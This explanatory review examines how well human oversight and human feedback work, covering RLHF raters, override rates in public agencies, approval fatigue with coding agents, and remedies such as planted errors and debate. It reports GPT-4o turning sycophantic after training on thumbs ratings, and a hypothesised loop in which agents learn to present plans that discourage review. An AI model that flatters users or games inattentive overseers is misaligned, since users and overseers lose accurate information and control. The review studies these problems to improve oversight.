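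On questions that have a right answer, choosing raters carefully may help more. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) found that when people rated the same answer twice, those who did well on a reasoning test gave the same verdict 92% of the time, compared with 45% for those who did badly. The experiment had only ten participants.

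### What developers disclose about raters

Outsiders usually have little evidence of whether a model's raters were competent. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of the main papers on RLHF, which found that most do not report how much their raters agreed. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the raters shared a standard or the developer averaged several conflicting ones.

Developers have also chosen and instructed raters in different ways, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes two approaches from 2022. It quotes Anthropic as letting its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely "as they see fit". Anthropic selected them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. DeepMind instead asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice.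 This makes a rater's work easier to check, but only against rules the company has written.

That early Anthropic work is unusually informative about its raters. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), all were based in the United States, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic described the data-work platforms and the workers' tasks in much the same terms as in its 2026 system card. The statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment* gives no figures for the workers' expertise, pay or agreement.

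Pay is hard to assess even in academic work. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how research papers on language technology reported on their annotators between 2018 and 2025, counts a paper as reporting compensation even if it says only that annotators were paid. The experiments described here report specific amounts. Beck and colleagues paid £1.95 for the ten tables, and Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement on a passage and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Readers can use such figures to work out how much time the pay would justify spending on each item.

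Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same workers may alternate between labelling disturbing material and ranking ordinary answers, and that distress from the labelling may affect their rankings. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal this effect if many of them shared it. Testing the idea requires records of workload, breaks and earlier assignments, which preference datasets usually leave out.

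The AI Act requires a deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but sets no such conditions for raters. The experiments suggest that competence is worth requiring of both overseers and raters, since non-experts missed most of the errors that required specialist knowledge to recognise. Training is less certain to help, since the psychiatrists had years of it and a joint session on the rating scales, yet still applied different standards.

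The two roles differ most clearly in authority. Suppose the strictest of the three psychiatrists oversaw a mental-health chatbot and had the powers that Article 14 describes. If an answer didn't make clear that it came from an AI, the psychiatrist could stop it from reaching the patient, or suspend the system if nearly every answer had the same fault. As a rater, the psychiatrist can only give the answer a 2, and a developer who averages the scores will combine it with a colleague's 4.

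## Records of oversight and feedback in systems in use

An employment office's or insurer's records show what reviewers did, such as how often they overrode a recommendation or how long they spent on a case. These records cover decisions that affected real people, but unlike experiments with planted errors, they rarely show whether the reviewers were right.

### How often officials override

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software scored each person's answers to 24 questions and proposed a profile. People in profile III had hardly any access to training or subsidised jobs. About a third of the unemployed were in that profile, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. A caseworker made the final choice, but had to justify it only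 when it differed from the software's.

Early figures showed case-workers accepting 99.4% of the proposed profiles, and later research put corrections below 4%. Yet many of them were critical of the algorithm. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, attribute their reluctance to override it partly to policy and to how the offices were organised. They also found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Some adjusted the answers they entered to get the profile they wanted. The official statistics counted these cases as agreement, so the override rate understated staff's influence.

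Automation bias therefore can't fully explain the Polish figures. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused on the mental limits of individual reviewers and neglected their circumstances. The paper sorts the influences on Polish staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The rule on justifications has a parallel in the labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues, where people also rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work.

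Nobody knows how many of the accepted profiles were wrong, either. The law required help appropriate to each person's needs, but the ministry tuned the scoring so that about 60% of people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. Officials did no statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work. Without a standard for a correct profile, there is no way to measure the accuracy of a case-worker who agreed with the software 99 times in 100.

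Since 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time. They also found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about black and white children, compared with a 9% gap in the staff's actual decisions. County officials called the comparison hypothetical because the county had never let the algorithm decide alone.

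A technical fault in the same system allowed a better test. For a time the software displayed some scores calculated from faulty data, and researchers could later work out what those scores should have been. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is some of the most encouraging evidence from real use that overseers can catch errors in individual cases. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that such oversight is more feasible where staff have training and experience in deciding without an automated system. Allegheny's staff had made these decisions before they had the tool, but people hired later may not have that experience.

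How often people override an algorithm does not show whether their overrides improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. A court's average override rate would not reveal this difference between judges.

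### An insurer's review times

Review times can reveal a failure that override rates do not. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published internal records from Cigna, an American health insurer. Cigna's software compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for, and sent mismatches to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

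Cigna replied that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The first point is fair, and it makes the example more useful because it shows that human review can be as empty with a very simple program as with an advanced one if the organisation lets staff approve the output in batches. On the second point, a patient whose claim is denied after treatment can still have to pay the bill.

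Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the review times are strong evidence that doctors did not consider patients individually. They are much weaker evidence that the denials were wrong, because most may have been correct under the policy if the list was sound and the diagnosis codes were accurate. A long review time wouldn't prove much about how carefully a file was read, since a reviewer may leave it open while answering email.

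Appeals could show which denials were mistaken, but only for people who appeal. Cigna had estimated that about 5% of people would appeal denials of one test it planned to add to the system. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than people who don't, so the share of successful appeals would not give the error rate for all denials.

### What a low override rate leaves open

An override rate mixes the errors a reviewer catches with the correct outputs the reviewer spoils. In the notation of the accuracy condition, it is d·e + f·(1−e), and very different values of d, e and f can produce the same total. Here are three invented employers whose officers each override 40 of 1,000 recommendations:

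| | Good tool, attentive officer | Poor tool, officer who trusts it | Officer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 200 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 38 | 32 | 4 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Errors left in place | 2 | 168 | 96 |

A regulator who saw only the override rate would have no reason to prefer the first employer to the others, but a small audit would distinguish them. Suppose an independent recruiter decides 50 of each employer's approved cases again without seeing the tool's recommendations. If the recruiter judges correctly, the expected number of errors is about 0.1 at the first employer, 9 at the second and 5 at the third. Checking the 40 overrides would then identify the officer who overrides at random, because only 4 of that officer's overrides were right.

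Such an audit works only where someone can establish the right answer, which was the difficulty in Poland. In hiring, experienced recruiters may also disagree about who deserved an interview. For some decisions an organisation can wait for the outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, but it usually sees the outcome only for people it accepted.

Mitchell and colleagues describe signs of weakening oversight that organisations could look for in their own records. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Reviewers may also spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, or stop asking for further information when the stakes rise. None of these signs proves inattention, because reviewers also get faster with practice. Planted errors give more direct evidence, since the organisation knows what a careful reviewer should have caught. Mitchell and colleagues warn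 that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to perform well on the measure instead of doing the job.

### People who approve an AI agent's actions

The most detailed recent figures come from software development, where people supervise AI agents that write code and run commands. Many of these agents ask permission before taking an action that could do damage. The user is then a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the action cannot go ahead until the user approves it.

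Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026. The company calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

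The approval rate alone cannot establish this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands, so 97% might even be too low. Anthropic also points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that people do engage when the question is what they want the agent to do. But users may also reject plans because their preferences have changed or the first draft was incomplete, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

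Anthropic got better evidence by planting errors. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so the false acceptance rate was 86.4%. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

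An automated reviewer, a separate AI classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

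These figures come from Anthropic, which used them to support its own product decision and benefits when customers leave its agent running for longer. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. The comparison of real sessions was not randomised, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Still, none of this easily explains a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, and the decline within sessions fits the theory of rare errors.

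Other research supports the idea that people approve for reasons unrelated to the action in front of them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that the review process contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, typically because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. Because the study covered only failures, these numbers don't show how often approval goes wrong.

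The second problem is that even attentive users may not understand what a command will do. Like the personnel officer who sees "212th" without reasons, a user can read every word of an obscure command and still not know what it will delete, and more effort would help very little.

#### What developers changed

Developers have mostly responded by asking people less often. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The reviewer, a classifier, lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

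OpenAI had introduced a similar option for its coding agent, Codex, in April, in which a separate agent reviews requests for approval so that the user doesn't have to. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that frequent requests had made users less safe. Some users turned off the restrictions, some wrote rules that permitted almost anything, and others approved commands they didn't fully understand. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, give much the same reason for a similar change, saying that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

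Automated review is probably better at catching dangerous commands than the typical user, but less clearly better than a careful one. Anthropic's earlier article says the automated reviewer is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and the company still recommends that people check changes to such systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant requests and an AI reviewer they have little or no control over. Users who choose the AI reviewer may be safer but have less say in what counts as dangerous.

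The change also moves people from approving each action in advance to interrupting the agent as it works, which is the role Baum and Laux think human overseers should have. In Anthropic's study of how people used Claude Code, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. These figures show a change of method but not necessarily better oversight, because it is unknown whether users interrupted at the right moments.

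### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approvals can also influence what a model learns. In an unusually public example, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in April 2025. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. OpenAI already used several reward signals, and one change added another based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

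OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI has not published the real weights, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the main signal stays in place. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings carry 10% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.22. If they carry 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. If a model initially gave each answer half the time, training at β=0.1 would make it give the honest answer 90% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

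Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and offered it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process included no evaluation for it.

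OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few experienced people. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

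The A/B test was a poor safeguard partly because its metrics, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, measured something close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve. If people tend to approve of flattery, their approval will push the model towards flattery in training and then make the flattering model look successful in testing. The expert testers were more independent because they judged the model against the company's written principles as well as their own taste. They noticed a problem but had no agreed way to stop the release.

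OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to expert testers, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The last promise would give testers authority closer to an overseer's, but over releases rather than individual answers.

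OpenAI's account is candid, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. The company called it an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have had to compare versions of the model trained with and without the ratings but otherwise identically, and it has not published such a comparison.

### When approval becomes training data

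Mitchell and colleagues fear that something similar could happen with AI agents, through a feedback loop in which training rewards agents for getting approval from tired overseers. A user who approves an agent's actions is supposed to prevent harm but is also trying to get work done. If the developer trains on the user's approvals, they also become human feedback. The agent may then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next user's review even more superficial.

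This happens, even if the developer doesn't intend it, whenever the developer measures approval but wants actions that somebody has checked and found correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe the person giving approval as the part of the reward system that the model can exploit.

Anthropic's figures suggest that an approval may be only weak evidence that a command is safe. Dangerous commands are presumably rare in normal use, so the overall approval rate of 97% is close to the rate for safe commands. The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous ones. An approval is therefore only about 1.12 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands are too. A rejection is more informative, since it is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a safe one. The exact ratios are unreliable because they combine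 data from ordinary users and paid testers, but a developer who learned mainly from rejections would have a better signal than one who counted approvals.

*Let the Agent Do It?* similarly concludes from its interviews that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than a preference for what the agent did. Paid raters can also disengage and use AI to grade for them, so the developer doesn't get the human feedback it paid for. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost the work because they had used AI to do it.

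The evidence for the loop is much stronger for its separate steps than for the loop as a whole:

| Step | What researchers or companies have observed | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers grow less attentive | Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on; practitioners describe the same habit | How far attention declines over months of real work |
| Developers train on users' approval | OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal for GPT-4o | Whether any developer rewards agents for approved permission requests |
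| Training favours what people approve without checking | GPT-4o became more sycophantic; in the disputed experiments by Wen and colleagues, wrong answers became more persuasive | Whether agents learn to present plans in ways that discourage review |
| The trained system makes overseers less attentive again | No direct observation | The complete loop |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the loop "potential". The GPT-4o case is the closest real example, but the people who rated ChatGPT's answers were saying whether they liked them, and nobody had asked them to prevent harm. Someone who approves an agent's command may not like it and may simply want the agent to continue. Flattery could explain the ratings, but fatigue more likely explains the approvals, so a remedy for one might not work for the other.

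The loop could be weaker than Mitchell and colleagues fear. Developers can check much of a coding agent's work with automatic tests, which aren't affected by fatigue. Automated reviewers also reduce the number of careless human approvals that could end up in training data, but an agent trained on an AI reviewer's approval could learn that reviewer's weaknesses instead. In hiring, however, no program can test whether a ranking was right, so a software company that retrained its tool on the personnel officer's clicks would have few other signals to correct the officer's mistakes.

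### The moral crumple zone

When someone approves a decision inattentively and it leads to harm, they are the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

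In a well-documented case from 2018, an Uber self-driving test car warned its operator too late and killed a pedestrian. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The investigators also criticised the company for doing too little to keep operators from becoming complacent. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

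The case is less one-sided than the metaphor suggests. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. So the operator had some control and misused it. The blame was still distributed unfairly, because the company faced no criminal charge even though it had designed a job in which long periods of boredom made that failure predictable.

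Laws that require human oversight could create more positions like this one. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the EU's data protection supervisor, examines common assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. Where those assumptions are false, the overseer's name in the file shows little more than who will take the blame.

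There is still a serious argument for naming a responsible person. Without one, an organisation can divide a decision among so many people and programs that nobody has to explain it. The rejected applicant needs someone who must explain why they were ranked 212th, even if that person cannot pay compensation. Responsibility can also change how people work. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants who knew they would have to justify their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds associated with automation bias. An overseer who expects to answer for a decision also has a reason to refuse an impossible caseload, if refusing is safe. McClune thinks it often isn't, and that workplaces penalise the person the AI Act relies on to override the system.

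This argument supports requiring the overseer to explain what happened much more than it supports punishing only the overseer. Cigna's doctors had put their names to the denials, but a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not have explained it to the patient. The managers who designed the batch procedure could have explained why nobody read the file. If the hospital group named both its personnel officer and the manager who set the officer's caseload, the applicant could ask the officer about the ranking and the manager about the eight seconds.

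## Trials of remedies and tests of compliance

Eight seconds is too little time to check a file, but more time doesn't guarantee better checking. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who spent about 20 minutes researching each answer were no more accurate than they would have been if they had accepted every answer. Researchers have therefore tried changing what reviewers see, when they see it and what they know about the AI. Some of these changes help people catch more errors, but most of the evidence comes from short experiments.

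### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An officer who sees that an applicant is ranked 212th before opening the CV may read it looking for reasons to agree with the ranking. One remedy is to hide the ranking until the officer has recorded a view. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes a person think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on a diagnosis.

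Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 online participants in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had a forcing feature, which meant they either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

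| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people corrected more than three times as many of the AI's errors, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, they also made less use of its correct suggestions. When the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss almost cancelled the larger gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) also note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that forcing reduces reliance on correct predictions. Participants who accepted every suggestion would have been right 75% of the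 time, much more often than either group was.

Forcing may still be worthwhile where an undetected error does more harm than a wrongful override. But the experiment found no significant difference between the three features, so it doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. Participants also found the forcing versions more complex. The benefit may not carry over to other work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. The methods were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

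For the hospital group, the main drawback would be the time required. If the officer spent five minutes on each CV before seeing its ranking, 300 applications would take 25 hours. But the employer would get a much better record because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, recording a person's view first creates an audit trail. If the officer first wrote "interview" and changed it to "reject" after seeing the ranking, the log would show the tool's influence, which can't be seen from an override rate.

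A second reviewer can provide a similar check. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch issue by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two ways to do this. One person can review another's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answers. Deciding separately prevents the first opinion from influencing the second, but it doubles the work.

### Explanations and the form of the advice

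Explanations are a popular remedy, although Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that results vary because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In their five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

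If the tool explains a low ranking with "no bookkeeping certificate found", the officer can look for the certificate in the file, and might find it under its Polish name. An explanation such as "profile similarity 0.41" gives the officer nothing to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account suggests that a provider should test whether an explanation makes errors quicker to find, as well as whether users understand it.

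An explanation can be easy to understand and still mislead. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Changing the form of the advice may help more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Participants' decisions became biased when a biased AI recommended what to do, but stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence. A ranking tool could similarly point out a missing certificate without giving the applicant a position out of 300. Somebody would then still have to compare the applicants, which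 is part of the work the employer bought the tool to do.

### Warnings

A warning is the cheapest remedy and the closest to the wording of Article 14(4)(b), the duty on awareness of automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants. Participants classified images of tissue from patients with an invented disease by judging which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong about all ten images of one type.

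In the first experiment, participants who were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten images. The error rate was 20% for participants who were told that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who were told nothing. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The warning didn't make participants noticeably worse on the images the AI got right.

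A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors in the second experiment. But in the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was advising people. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the affected images and unwarned participants 35%. A group that worked without AI misclassified 4%.

Vicente and Matute also tested whether people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. Error rates were 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for those who had never had AI advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. This is weak evidence, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

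The participants' own estimates matter most for Article 14. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both assisted groups said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They still followed many of its wrong suggestions. Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is slightly different from knowing one's own tendency to trust it, but the result is a reason to doubt that awareness alone makes oversight effective. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a research review from June 2026 also found that warning labels on chatbots may be a weak safeguard.

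### Planted errors

Planting known errors among real cases can show how many an overseer catches, as it did when Anthropic slipped dangerous commands into its testers' sessions. Airport security routinely uses this method. In Threat Image Projection, as the EDPS describes it, software inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS argues that this keeps screeners attentive and helps them learn, but it gives no figure for the improvement.

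Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends something similar for meeting Article 14(4)(b). Its guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) describes a "forced error" mode that makes a system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must notice it and enter the right one. The provider would build the mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real error.

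This restriction protects patients and applicants, but overseers may be more alert when they know they are being tested. An employer could test them without alerting them or harming real applicants by adding invented applicants to the live queue, as airports add invented threats, and removing them before any letter goes out. For example, the hospital group might insert a strong application with a wrongly low ranking. If the officer approved the ranking, the software would then reveal the test.

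Such a test needs enough planted errors. If the officer catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If the officer catches 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. The test also needs rankings known to be correct, because an officer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

Planting errors can have lasting side effects. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes an experiment in which participants trusted an AI less as its advice got worse, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. Telling officers immediately which errors were planted might prevent this. Frequent planting also makes errors more common, which may keep officers alert, but the test result then overstates how well they would do without planted errors.

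Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also propose that overseers regularly practise without AI, and that nobody who benefits when the output is approved should be an overseer. These proposals are reasonable and draw on research on automation, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test them.

### What Article 14 requires

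Article 14 allows all these remedies but makes none of them compulsory in a form that would guarantee better checking.

| Remedy | Main cost | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the ranking | Time to read each CV, and less use of correct advice | Article 14(3) permits it, as part of the software or as an instruction to the employer |
| Explanations | Design work, and the risk of misplaced trust | Article 14(4)(c) requires that overseers can interpret the output, but not that explanations help them find errors |
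| Warnings | Very little | The most literal way to meet Article 14(4)(b) |
| Planted errors | Preparing cases, monitoring staff, and possible loss of trust | Article 14 permits them but does not mention them |
| Breaks, smaller caseloads and practice without AI | Slower decisions | Article 14 ignores them, though "necessary support" in Article 26(2) could cover them |

A provider who follows the wording closely will therefore probably choose warnings and explanations, the two remedies with the least consistent evidence behind them.

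### AI critiques and debates

Planted errors can reveal inattentive raters, but they don't help careful raters who lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to solve this problem by giving raters help from AI. A rater might read a critique, in which a model lists possible faults in an output, or judge a debate between two models that defend different answers.

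In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tested a model that critiques computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Debates have also helped human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories that they could not read in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who knew the story, and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of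 the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the judges had evidence they could easily check.

These results don't show that debate beats deferring to a model. In both experiments, the researchers assigned one debater to the wrong answer, so a judge who always trusted the same debater would have been right about half the time. In practice, a developer can ask a good model for its best answer, which is much harder to beat. When Recchia and colleagues made that comparison, participants who had read arguments for both answers did slightly worse than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

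Later work moved closer to real disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged contested claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. The improvement was largest among people who already held mainstream views. As in the earlier experiments, the single adviser could be arguing for the wrong side.

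The best evidence that people can improve on a model's own judgement comes from dividing decisions between the two. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI check the facts in AI-written text. Using the AI's rating when its confidence was high and a person's rating otherwise gave better results than either alone. People who had an AI assistant relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They judged its reliability better when it showed only search results and evidence.

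*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes a similar method for systems in use. The machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The machine decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For some tasks, this method made the joint decisions more accurate. In hiring, however, applicants whose cases the machine decided alone would not get the individual review that others did, and the employer might breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

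Dividing the work by confidence raises no such problem for raters, because their choices do not decide anyone's application. But a model can be confidently wrong, and to find this out developers would need to have people occasionally check its confident answers. These experiments measured how accurately people judged outputs, so they also do not show how much better a model trained on those judgements would be.

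### Testing compliance

An authority that has to decide whether oversight is "effective" can examine documents or measure performance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe these as two ends of a range. At one end, an auditor with a checklist might verify that the overseer has learned about automation bias, has had adequate training and has access to a stop button. At the other end, researchers would watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, override them correctly and intervene when necessary.

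The payroll officer who approved 300 rankings in 40 minutes could pass the checklist. Adding items, such as a maximum caseload, would make it harder to pass, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no natural end. Checklists also cover some conditions better than others. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. An auditor can check in a minute whether the "reject ranking" button works, but it takes much longer to find out whether the officer is too tired to use it or afraid of annoying a manager.

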